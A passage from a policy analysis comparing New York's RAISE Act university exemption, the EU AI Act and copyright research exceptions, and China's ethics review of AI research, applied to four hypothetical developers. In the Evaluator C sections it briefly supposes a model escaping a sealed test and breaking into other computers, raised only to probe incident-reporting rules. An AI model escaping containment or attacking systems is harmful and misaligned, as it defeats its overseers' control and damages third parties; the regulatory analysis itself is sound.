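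Public universities may be outside the act altogether. Both versions define "person" by a list of private bodies ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". The State University of New York (SUNY) and the City University of New York (CUNY) are public institutions, so they could argue that they aren't "persons" and therefore can't be frontier developers, whatever work they do.

### Who belongs to Empire AI

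The amended act also exempts Empire AI, the body behind the academic supercomputer at the University at Buffalo. Empire AI's *Who We Are* lists ten members. Two are public, SUNY and CUNY. Six are private universities: Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The other two are Mount Sinai's Icahn medical school and a research center, the Flatiron Institute.

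RPI described an early funding plan that included up to $275 million from the state and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private partners. The private partners included the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP who now chairs Empire AI's board. By June 2025 the total had passed $500 million, including up to $340 million in state capital funding, according to a statement from the governor in EIN Presswire's *$40 Million to Launch Empire AI Beta Supercomputer*.

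The exemption covers the "consortium" and the "institute". Under the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), the consortium is the non-profit corporation that builds and manages the facility, and the institute is the state-owned facility. Neither term refers to the ten members, so a member university still has to rely on the separate exemption for universities.

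Unlike that exemption, the one for Empire AI isn't limited to academic research. If the corporation trained a frontier model and sold access to it, the act still wouldn't apply. Commercial involvement is a real possibility. The state's annual report on the institute must list its private partners and the number of small businesses that have used the supercomputer, according to the New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024). A business that trained its own frontier model there would probably still be subject to the act, since it would be the developer and the exemption names only the corporation and the facility.

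### Could Empire AI train a frontier model?

Empire AI's first system, Alpha, now has 192 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s and similar H200s. The second, Beta, cost $40 million, came fully online in August 2026 and has 288 B200s. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 31 million B200 hours, so Beta would need about 12 years, or six with 8-bit numbers. A rack of newer chips is rated at 3.6×10^17 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*. Four such racks, the number in Beta, would need more than two years even if they always ran at that speed.

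Researchers also have to share the machine. Columbia's page lists the combined output of Alpha and Beta as 6.3 million "service units" a year, of which each institution gets 700,000. An hour on one Beta chip uses two units. A university that used its whole yearly share on Beta could perform about 1.1×10^24 operations, roughly 1% of the threshold. A new Columbia project can initially request 2,000 units, enough for about 3×10^21 operations.

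The permanent system, Gamma, should be much larger. Hochul broke ground on its building in November 2026. Empire AI expects to complete the facility by the end of 2027, while Columbia's page lists early 2028. HR&A Advisors expect Gamma to be at least five times as capable as Alpha and Beta. If that means five times their combined capability, one team with sole use of Gamma could perform 10^26 operations in about two years, or one year with 8-bit numbers. More than 300 projects were already waiting for Beta, so Empire AI is very unlikely to give one team the whole machine for a year.

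Other public machines are closer to the threshold. *Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a supercomputer in Bristol, England, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. It would need about nine months to reach the threshold with 8-bit numbers. Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, performs up to 2×10^19 8-bit operations per second, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. At 40% utilization, it would reach the threshold in about five months. A New York university that used Lux could still claim the act's exemption, which depends on where the university is, not where the computer is.

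### A project paid for by a company

Three arrangements show how uncertain the exemption is. In the simplest, a company pays a private New York university $200 million to train a frontier model. University staff design and run the training, and the company gets a licence to sell the model.

The act doesn't specify whether company funding prevents a project from being academic research. Companies have long paid for research that ends up in journals, so funding alone is a poor test. A contract that lets the company block publication would be much stronger evidence that the project is a commercial service. The act also has no rule for deciding whether the university or the company "trained" the model if the company directs the training or supplies the chips.

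The act's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the university and the company together might count as one frontier developer. That group would not be an accredited university, so the exemption might not protect it. The act is also unclear about whether the group's revenue would include everything both members earn.

### A spin-out that licenses a university model

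A New York university could also train a frontier model for research, and some of the researchers could then leave to start a company that licenses it. A study by HR&A Advisors for a group called Friends of Empire AI lists patents and spin-offs among the supercomputer's possible benefits, so this is realistic at a smaller scale.

The spin-out isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model. It could fine-tune the model and sell it to millions of people without publishing a report, unless it used more than 10^26 operations of its own.

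The university's position is less clear. Making a model available to a third party for use counts as deploying it, and a commercial licence does not look much like academic research. The state could therefore argue that the university owes a report for the release, and a safety framework if its revenue is above $500 million. The university could reply that it trained the model as academic research and that licensing the results is a normal part of research. If the university is right, a frontier model could be on sale in New York with nobody responsible for it under the act.

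The 2025 version would have made the spin-out responsible if the university had transferred all its rights. A licence would not have done so, because the university would have kept some rights. The amendment removed that protection and did not replace it.

### An institute that isn't a university

The Flatiron Institute, part of the Simons Foundation, does scientific research in New York City but isn't an accredited university. If it trained a frontier model on Gamma, it would be a frontier developer, even though Columbia would be exempt for doing the same work on the same machine. Flatiron's membership of Empire AI doesn't exempt it, because the exemption covers the corporation and the facility, not its members. Flatiron could argue that exempting the facility also exempts work done there, but that reading would also exempt a business using the machine.

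The institute's duties would depend on revenue. The Simons Foundation would count as an affiliate if it controls the institute, but the act doesn't specify whether a foundation's investment gains are part of its gross revenue. Depending on the answer, the institute might owe a full safety framework or only a short report on release, which it couldn't be fined for failing to publish.

An independent institute can follow the same scientific norms as a university. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, for example, publishes the weights, training data and code for its language models, which is more than many university laboratories do. An exemption based on purpose could cover such institutes, but one based on accreditation can't. The European tests for research are partly based on purpose.

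### The case for exempting universities

Supporters of the exemption can point to universities' limited resources. Secunda said at Gamma's groundbreaking that there is now "less money for academia" (WXXI News, *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus*, 2026). *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) finds a wide gap between universities' computers and those of national laboratories and large technology companies. Paying for a safety framework, quarterly risk summaries and a share of the regulator's costs would take money from research.

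This is a good reason to protect ordinary academic projects, but the compute threshold already protects them. A project that reaches 10^26 operations uses computing time worth about $125 million at 2026 B200 prices. Anyone able to organize that much computing can afford to write a report listing a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The cost argument is more persuasive for the framework and the quarterly summaries.

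Open science is a better argument for the exemption. The act's stated aims mainly concern transparency, and researchers who publish their methods and results already provide much of what it requires. Outside experts can also examine a published model far more thoroughly than a company's summary of its own tests. But the exemption doesn't require universities to publish anything. Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone, which makes it more important to assess the risks first.

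Universities also currently pose little risk of the kind the act covers. Empire AI's own figures show how far its members are from training a frontier model. But this means the exemption has almost no effect today. It will matter only when a university can cross the threshold, and by then its model might be as capable as those the act was written for.

### The case against

The main objection is that the danger of a model doesn't depend on who trained it. The act's own definition of catastrophic risk, like the FRONTIER Act's, is based on the harm a model could contribute to. Someone who steals a model from a university could do the same damage as someone who steals an identical one from a company. Universities also employ many visitors and students on short contracts, which can make it harder to control who can access the weights.

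Critics can also point out that the exemption gives companies a reason to move work to a campus. A company could fund the training, let a university carry it out, and license the finished model. But the company would have to share control with academics and risk a court deciding that it had trained the model itself, and the current duties are light enough that few companies would go to the trouble. If New York later required a licence or a long review before training, the incentive would be much greater, and the missing transfer clause would matter more.

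The exemption is also hard to check. A university that decides its project is academic research doesn't have to tell the state or record its reasons. Bommasani and colleagues warned about this problem of self-assessment, although here the university judges its purpose instead of measuring its computing power.

On balance, the case for a complete exemption is weak. Filing a short notice and incident reports would cost a university very little, and the state would learn from them that the university had trained a frontier model. Exempting universities only from the upper tier would address most of the concern about cost.

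### The four test actors under the RAISE Act

Company A would have been a large developer under the 2025 version because its run of 3×10^26 operations cost well over $100 million. Under the amended act, it is a large developer because its revenue is $800 million. If its model has a link to New York, it must publish a framework and register with the state by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open.

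Consortium B's position depends on where the university is and how the members organized the project. The table assumes that someone uses the published model in New York.

| Who trains Consortium B's model | Position under the amended act |
|---|---|
| Private university in New York | Exempt if the project is academic research |
| SUNY or CUNY | Probably outside the act, because they are public bodies |
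| Private university in another state | Frontier developer, and large if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Separate non-profit that no member controls | Frontier developer, and large only if its own revenue exceeds $500 million |

Even the private New York university might lose its exemption if the state treated it and its corporate sponsor as a group acting in concert. The 2025 version also left unclear how to count the run's cost. The text referred to costs "incurred to pay for compute", and the consortium might have paid nothing for its time on a public supercomputer, even though the run was worth at least $150 million at market prices.

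Evaluator C has no duties because it trains no models, so it would gain nothing by moving to a university. A new centre at Binghamton University, part of SUNY, will do similar work. The Paypers reports that it will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. Whether Evaluator C or the centre ran a test, the developer would have to report any critical safety incident that occurred during it. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped during a test and broke into another company's computers, the developer would usually not have to report it on that ground.

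Researcher D is outside both versions because the fine-tuned model totals only about 4×10^25 operations. Whether the professor did the work for the university or the start-up doesn't matter, but it would if New York lowered its threshold to 10^25 and counted the original training. Columbia's rules for using Empire AI are stricter about dual status than the act. Only researchers with a full-time appointment can propose a project, so a half-time professor like Researcher D could not apply.

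## European exemptions by purpose and by status

New York exempts universities because of their status. The EU's 2024 AI Act instead exempts research based on its purpose or timing, regardless of who does it. EU copyright law is closer to New York's approach because it gives special rights to "research organisations", though it limits how much influence a company may have over them.

### The AI Act's two research exemptions

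Most duties in the AI Act fall on a provider, the person or body that develops an AI model or system and places it on the market or puts it into service. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. Placing a model or system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, including the provider's own use.

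The European Union's AI Act sets out its two research exemptions in *Article 2*, which defines the act's scope. Article 2(6) excludes a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built it and put it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

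The Article 2(6) exemption can last for a model's whole life, as long as science remains its only purpose. Article 2(8) also covers work with a commercial aim, but only until release. Neither article mentions universities. According to Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, the test is whether the activity is exclusively scientific research, though whether the organization is public or private may be a clue.

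A company can therefore use both exemptions. When a drug company builds a model to predict the shapes of proteins, Article 2(8) covers the development work. If its scientists then use the model only for basic research, Article 2(6) may cover that use.

A university can lose both exemptions. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a hospital research unit that builds a system to diagnose lung cancer and then uses it in routine care. Article 2(8) no longer applies because the system is in service, and research is not its sole purpose because it is also used in treating patients. In another of their examples, a university buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research. The system still isn't exempt, because the company didn't develop it solely for research. But this has a limited effect on the university, since the company remains the provider and owes most of the duties.

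Tests in real-world conditions are the hardest part of Article 2(8) to apply. The act defines these tests as temporary trials of a system, outside a laboratory, for its intended purpose. Meszaros and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that listens in a hospital room and sends its recordings to a laboratory, without showing doctors any results. They think this might count as a real-world test, which would require approval and the patients' consent. If the developers were only checking the hardware or the data connection, the exemption might still apply.

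### Notice of a model still in training

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them with final authority. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

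A model that can only forecast the weather, play chess or transcribe speech doesn't count as a general-purpose model, even if training it took 10^24 operations. Many specialized scientific models therefore need no research exemption from these rules. The American draft rule on large training runs did not exclude such narrow models.

The Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations applies to everyone, but developers' status influenced where the Commission set it. In choosing the threshold, the Commission set aside several smaller models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the act should cover. At 2026 H100 prices, 10^23 operations cost about $175,000, which many universities could afford.

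A much higher threshold separates ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, and reaching it costs about $17.5 million at the same prices.

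Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the first large training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 should send the figure, to two significant digits, and explain the calculation. The notice may therefore be due before large-scale training begins, which would give officials earlier warning than the quarterly notices in the American draft.

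A duty to give notice about a model still in training is difficult to reconcile with Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, under which the act does not apply to development before release. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, a model still in training isn't a general-purpose model, so nobody could owe a notice about it.

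The best argument for the Commission's interpretation is that a specific rule should prevail over a general one. Article 52 covers models that "will" meet a threshold, and that word would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Legislators also wrote in the act's preamble that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The preamble's numbered paragraphs, called recitals, help courts interpret the act but do not bind them.

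Even on this reading, the duty depends on intention, because only someone who places a model on the market is a provider. A company that starts a run of 2×10^25 operations and plans to sell the result has to notify the Commission, but a university that trains the same model only to study it does not, unless it later decides to release the model. Outsiders can't see what a developer intends, and California's definition of a frontier developer has the same weakness.

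A provider can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. It has to supply evidence, such as forecasts of the model's test scores, and the European Commission won't accept planned safeguards as proof that the risk is gone. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. They also apply during development, because the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the first large training run and expects risk assessment throughout. Article 2(8) therefore exempts a company with a commercial model above 10^25 operations from very little.

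### Consortia and people who modify models

The American texts mostly leave it unclear which member of a consortium owes a duty, but the Commission's guidelines set a default. If a consortium has a model developed for it and places the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. A company that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name is the provider. So a company that paid a New York university to train a model and sold it in Europe under its own name would owe the European duties itself.

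Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The model that Researcher D fine-tunes took 4×10^25 operations to train, which is above the European systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The threshold for modifying it is a third of its training compute, or about 1.3×10^25 operations. Researcher D uses 10^22, less than a thousandth of that. If the original developer hadn't published its compute and Researcher D couldn't estimate it, the modification threshold would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. Researcher D would still be using less than a three-hundredth of that amount.

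Researcher D's budget is too small to meet the one-third criterion for a typical general-purpose model. A modification of 10^22 operations exceeds a third of the original compute only if the original took less than 3×10^22 operations, and a model that small normally isn't general-purpose.

For much larger projects, the criterion also treats modifying a model more leniently than training one. A company could add 1.2×10^25 operations to the same open model, at a cost of about $21 million, and stay below a third of the model's original training compute. If it used the same compute to train a new model from scratch, the law would presume systemic risk. The European Commission justifies a relative threshold on the grounds that the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. But a relative threshold allows the largest additions to the most capable models, where a modification could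 matter most.

The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat Researcher D as a provider if the virology data greatly increased the model's risk. That decision would fit the underlying test better than the compute figure does, but a professor would struggle to predict it because the guidelines give no other number or test.

### Apertus, an open model from public institutions

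In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token. The model uses about two of the six to process the token, and the training method uses about four to work out how to change the weights. For Apertus, this gives:

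6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 operations.

The main training run for Apertus took about 6.3×10^24 operations, which is 63% of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and 63 times the 10^23 figure for a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning would have to add well over half as much compute again to reach the systemic-risk threshold. At 2026 H100 prices, the main run would cost about $11 million. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, took about 7×10^23 operations, so it also counts as general-purpose.

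The developers of Apertus could have tried to claim a research exemption, but they prepared for the act as though it applied. They published a training data summary and documentation based on the EU's code of practice alongside the weights, and said they had taken the act's transparency duties into account. They also excluded data from websites that had opted out of AI crawlers, including pages collected before the opt-out. An exemption would have been hard to defend anyway, because the telecoms company Swisscom offered Apertus to business customers, so scientific research was not its only purpose.

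Apertus's developers published more than the AI Act requires. If a model is trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and released under a free and open-source licence, its provider doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. A provider from outside the EU doesn't need a representative there. Either way, the provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the same team trained a model with 120 billion parameters on the same amount of data, it would use about 1.1×10^25 operations and lose all these exemptions.

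### Publishing a model as part of research

Most academic models are much smaller than Apertus, but researchers routinely publish them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that this can make researchers providers without their realizing it. The exemption in Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but doesn't mention placing it on the market, and the one in Article 2(8) ends once a model is on the market. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market, so publishing weights this way could take a project out of both exemptions.

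Major AI conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that the exemptions can conflict with this practice. If the act applied, a small laboratory might need the same kind of risk management and record-keeping as a company. Wernick and Meding point out that universities can be fined too, and that fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, can reach €15 million.

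One of the three replies Wernick and Meding also consider is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, so courts should interpret the act narrowly when it affects research. Another is that the act is mainly a product safety law and research isn't a product. They answer that the act already protects science through its exemptions and is also meant to protect fundamental rights.

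The remaining reply seems stronger. A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a researcher who shares results usually isn't doing business. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, takes into account how regularly and with what intention someone supplies products, and does not normally treat occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists as commercial. Wernick and Meding object that the concept is broad and can include non-profit bodies. They are right, but the Blue Guide's criteria still distinguish many cases. A doctoral student who uploads the model from one experiment is probably not a provider, while an institution that releases a series of models with a telecoms company probably is.

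Wernick and Meding advise researchers to reduce the uncertainty by publishing models rather than complete systems and permitting only research uses. They acknowledge that this works less well for general-purpose models. The Commission doesn't accept a research-only licence as free and open-source, so a university that followed the advice with a model like Apertus might lose the concessions for open models without securing a research exemption.

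### No definition of scientific research

The act doesn't define scientific research, and other EU laws offer conflicting guidance. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the legal scholar Michèle Finck has compared the act with the EU's data protection law. That law's preamble calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes applied research, technological development and privately funded work. On that reading, much of what AI companies do would be scientific research.

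Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, prefers a narrower reading. Recital 25 of the EU's AI Act mentions "product-oriented research" separately and exempts it only before release, which suggests that it isn't scientific research under Article 2(6). He compares this with the EU's chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific research from research on products and processes. That regulation defines scientific research more precisely, as experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI Act sets no limit on the size of exempt research models.

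The two readings lead to different results when a company uses AI to develop better AI. If technological development counts as scientific research, a company could claim that an internal model that designs its successors is permanently exempt. On Pistillo's reading, the company is developing its next product, so Article 2(6) doesn't apply. His reading fits the text better, because legislators would have had little reason to mention product-oriented research separately if it were already permanently exempt.

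A definition alone would not solve the problem of mixed projects. Meszaros and colleagues note that public funders sometimes require universities to have a company as a partner, even for research with no obvious application. Researchers also change their plans. In one of the paper's examples, a team starts developing a system to detect skin cancer in patients, then decides to use it only for research. It is unclear whether the team's original aim rules out the exemption. The opposite change is easier to judge, because a research system that starts treating patients is no longer exempt. But a company could still call an early version research to delay its duties.

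Pistillo replies to such criticism that the exemptions make sense together. Article 2(8) protects any development before use, and Article 2(6) adds a narrow permanent exemption for purely scientific models. This convincingly explains how the provisions fit together, and it means that a project with a corporate partner is exempt during development. But neither exemption covers the project once the partners start using the model, because the "sole purpose" requirement in Article 2(6) rules out even a minor second aim.

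Meszaros and colleagues want clearer definitions, guidance on when research becomes use, and transparency requirements for projects with private partners. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but left the wording of both exemptions unchanged.

### Research organisations in copyright law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive, Directive 2019/790, covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works to find patterns. Mining usually involves copying the works, so without an exception it could infringe copyright.

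Under Article 4 of the directive, anyone may mine works to which they have lawful access, for any purpose, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. Article 3 lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural institutions, such as libraries, mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects, which companies can't do. A contract can't take this right away.

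A research organisation is a university, research institute or other body whose main goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. No company that has a "decisive influence" over it may have preferential access to its results.

Article 3 tests both an organization's status and its activity, which must be scientific research. But the detailed part of the test concerns status, and outsiders can check much of it from the organization's legal form, accounts and members. *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) connects the definition with AI research as well as text mining.

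The definition allows a company to fund a research organisation or supply its computers. A company can even have a decisive influence over the organisation, as long as it doesn't get preferential access to the results. The directive's preamble gives examples of such influence, including control through shares or membership. New York's exemption for universities has no comparable condition.

A university that relies on this right can still face a difficulty if it releases a general-purpose model. The AI Act requires the model's provider to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive, even if the model is open-source, but the university may have been entitled to ignore those opt-outs when it collected its data for research. The Swiss developers of Apertus avoided the problem by respecting opt-outs from the start. Switzerland is outside the EU, and its copyright law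 lets anyone do this kind of copying for scientific research.

### The LAION case

A lawsuit against LAION, a small non-profit association in Hamburg, tested the definition. In 2021 and 2022 LAION built LAION-5B, a free list of nearly six billion links to online images with a description of each. To build it, LAION downloaded the images and used software to check whether they matched their descriptions. The photographer Robert Kneschke found a link to one of his pictures in the list. LAION had copied a watermarked preview from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloads, and Kneschke sued over that copy.

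Stability AI had helped fund LAION's work and trained its image generator on part of the dataset, and some of LAION's members worked at AI companies. Kneschke argued that because of these ties, LAION was not entitled to rights meant for non-commercial research.

Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It held that building a dataset can be scientific research if others can later use it to gain knowledge, even if the dataset itself contains no new findings. It found LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies could use it too. The court also held that companies' activities didn't become LAION's own because individual members did paid work for them. The plaintiff, Kneschke, had not shown that a company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results.

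Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It found that LAION could rely on the research right. It found that LAION could also rely on the general right to mine, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could read the agency's prohibition, which was in ordinary language. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The case concerned one copy LAION made while assembling a dataset. It didn't settle whether a research organisation may train a large commercial-grade model under the same right. Kangxin's *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training* criticises the 2024 judgment for treating LAION as a research organisation with little analysis and for confusing text and data mining with AI training. The paper also suggests that commercial developers may begin to explore partnerships with organisations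 that have research rights.

The meaning of decisive influence is also unsettled. A company that provides 90% of a laboratory's computing power might have no votes on its governing body, yet the laboratory could hardly continue without it. Outsiders such as Kneschke rarely see the contracts that would show who gets the results first, and the Hamburg court expected him to produce the evidence. A regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain it more easily.

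In *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues propose more flexible rules on partnerships and a mandatory, open-ended exemption for research. These changes would help mixed projects, but they would also move copyright law closer to a purpose test and the uncertainty that comes with one.

### Dual status under the two laws

For a project that involves both a university and a company, the copyright test works better than the AI Act's. It allows companies to fund research and withholds the exemption only when a company has both control and privileged access. Under the AI Act, a sponsor's plan to use the model commercially could prevent the project from having a "sole purpose", even if the sponsor didn't control the work.

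The university in Consortium B would keep its text and data mining rights unless the corporate sponsor had decisive influence over it and saw the results early. Publishing the weights to everyone at the same time is good evidence that the sponsor had no early access. Under the AI Act, however, publishing makes an exemption harder to claim, because people can then use the model for any purpose.

The AI Act is simpler to apply to a person with two employers, because it depends on what the model is for and not on whether Researcher D was working for the university or the start-up. Under copyright law, the employer matters. If Researcher D mines virology papers as part of the university's research, the university's rights cover the copying, but if the start-up does the mining, it has to respect opt-outs.

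The start-up might still benefit, because Researcher D could do the mining at the university and later bring the fine-tuned model to the start-up. Under the definition, this would be a problem only if the start-up had decisive influence over the university, which is very unlikely. A court could ask whether the mining was really for scientific research, but that is again a question about purpose.

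The copyright definition is the better model for an exemption based on status. A state that wanted to keep an exemption like New York's could add the condition on company influence and require universities to record who funds each large project and who gets access to the results. It would still be exempting universities for reasons unrelated to the danger of their models.

### The four test actors under the AI Act

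Company A trained its model with 30 times the compute at which the act presumes systemic risk. If the company intends to supply the model in the EU, it has to notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties, regardless of its revenue or research spending.

The answer is less certain if Company A only uses the model internally. The act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But it also treats a provider's own model as on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this covers many internal uses, although he considers the question open. If Company A's staff in the EU rely on the model to run a service for customers, the act probably applies. If they use it only to help design the next model, the answer depends on whether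 that work counts as essential to a product and whether it is scientific research. If Company A uses the model only in its American offices, with no effect in the EU, the act probably does not apply.

Consortium B's run is 12 times the European threshold, so whether failed runs count hardly matters here. If publishing the weights counts as commercial, the university is probably the provider, since it leads the project. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the university from any of the duties for models with systemic risk.

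The university's best argument would be that giving away research results isn't a commercial activity. The company's funding and any plans it has to use the model would weaken that argument. A consortium outside the EU could instead clearly and unequivocally exclude use of the model in the EU. According to the European Commission, a company that nevertheless built the model into a product for the EU market would become the provider.

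Evaluator C neither trains nor supplies models, so it isn't a provider. Article 2(8) exempts its tests of unreleased models unless they take place in real-world conditions. That limit doesn't fit its work very well, because the act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, such as a diagnostic tool in a hospital. Evaluator C instead switches off a model's safeguards to see what it could do if misused. If such a model escaped a sealed test and attacked a real computer, it would be acting in the real world but not for its intended purpose. The client would have most of the relevant duties, because the provider of a model with systemic risk must have it tested and report serious incidents.

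Researcher D is far below the one-third criterion and so normally wouldn't become a provider, whether the work was for the university or the start-up. The original developer remains responsible for assessing the model's systemic risk, including the risk that others will fine-tune it. Researcher D could still lose the Article 2(6) exemption for a complete system built on the model if the start-up used that system to develop a drug for sale, but few duties would apply without a high-risk use.

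## China's ethics review of AI research

China's rules apply to AI research earlier than the EU's AI Act, which does not regulate most research until a model is close to release. Since 1 December 2023, researchers in China whose work may pose ethical risks have had to submit it first to a committee, which can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. Such committees began in medicine and the life sciences and later spread to other fields, according to Huang's *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* (2024).

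### The 2023 measures

The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the rules in September 2023. Under the rules, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), research needs review if it studies people, uses their personal data or involves laboratory animals. The rules also cover any other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. They set no threshold for computing power, revenue or spending.

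AI projects most obviously fall under the last category, but many more could require review because they use personal data. The text used to train a large language model nearly always includes personal data, so on a literal reading most large training runs need review.

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own work. An organization must set up an ethics committee if it works in a field such as AI, medicine or the life sciences and its research touches on ethically sensitive areas, a phrase the measures don't define. Other organizations may set one up if they need it. A committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in the field, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, and people from outside the organization.

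The project leader first assesses the project's risks using the organization's own method. If the measures cover the project, the leader applies to the committee with a research plan, a list of risks and safeguards, the funding source and how the team will announce its results. At least five members must attend the meeting and two-thirds of those present must agree, so as few as four members can approve a project. The committee then checks on the project, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it.

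### Work that needs a second review

Seven activities listed in an appendix need approval from the committee and then from a panel of at least five outside experts, which a provincial or national authority organizes. Committee members can't join the panel for the same project. Each stage normally has a 30-day limit, so the two together can take about two months, or longer if the committee extends its deadline.

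Four of the listed activities are biological or medical, such as altering the genes of human embryos or testing brain implants on patients. The other three concern AI:

- developing systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour, emotions or health;
- developing models, apps or other systems that can mobilize public opinion or steer how society thinks;
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

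The last item might include a driverless car or software that adjusts a patient's medication without a doctor. The item on public opinion could be the broadest, because a chatbot with millions of users can influence what they think. A strict official could send almost any general-purpose model to a second review on that ground.

A model doesn't go on the list just because it can break into computers or help someone make a pathogen, the abilities that most worry American lawmakers. A committee should still review such a model for risks to public order or health, but no outside panel has to review it.

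### What the activity decides and what the institution decides

Whether a project needs review depends on the activity, since the same project needs it at a university, a hospital or a company. The institution affects who carries out the review. The review requirement isn't strictly a hybrid trigger, because people outside institutions need a review too. Only the duty to set up a committee is a hybrid, because it applies to organizations that do a certain kind of research.

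This design avoids several problems with New York's exemption for universities. Nobody has to define academic research, and a company can't escape review by paying a university to do the work. A dangerous project needs approval no matter how little it costs.

But the trigger for review is vaguer than a compute threshold, since two committees could reasonably disagree about whether the same model threatens public order. The project leader also makes the first judgement, and if they see no ethical risk, the committee may never hear of the project. New York's exemption has the same problem with self-assessment.

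A company's committee may also have to judge projects that the company depends on for income, much as American institutions review their own research on dangerous pathogens. Outside members and conflict-of-interest rules reduce this problem, and the second review reduces it further for listed work. For all other projects, the state may see little more than the committee's annual report. Authorities can punish an organization for skipping a review, but the measures set no fines and rely on other laws for penalties.

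### The AI measures of 2026

In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft special rules for AI, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final version is now in force. According to the Chinese text in *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of the research institute 中国科学院物理研究所, the measures were issued and took effect on 20 March 2026. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say the measures were published and took effect on 2 April. State media call the measures a "guideline" in English, as in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), but they impose duties.

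The AI measures cover research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks, and they add human dignity to the risks in the 2023 text. Reviewers look at human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy. On control, they ask whether a system can withstand extreme conditions, whether its users can intervene and whether the team has an emergency plan. The measures provide several procedures:

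| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most projects | At least five committee members | 30 days |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes, routine follow-up | At least two committee members | 30 days |
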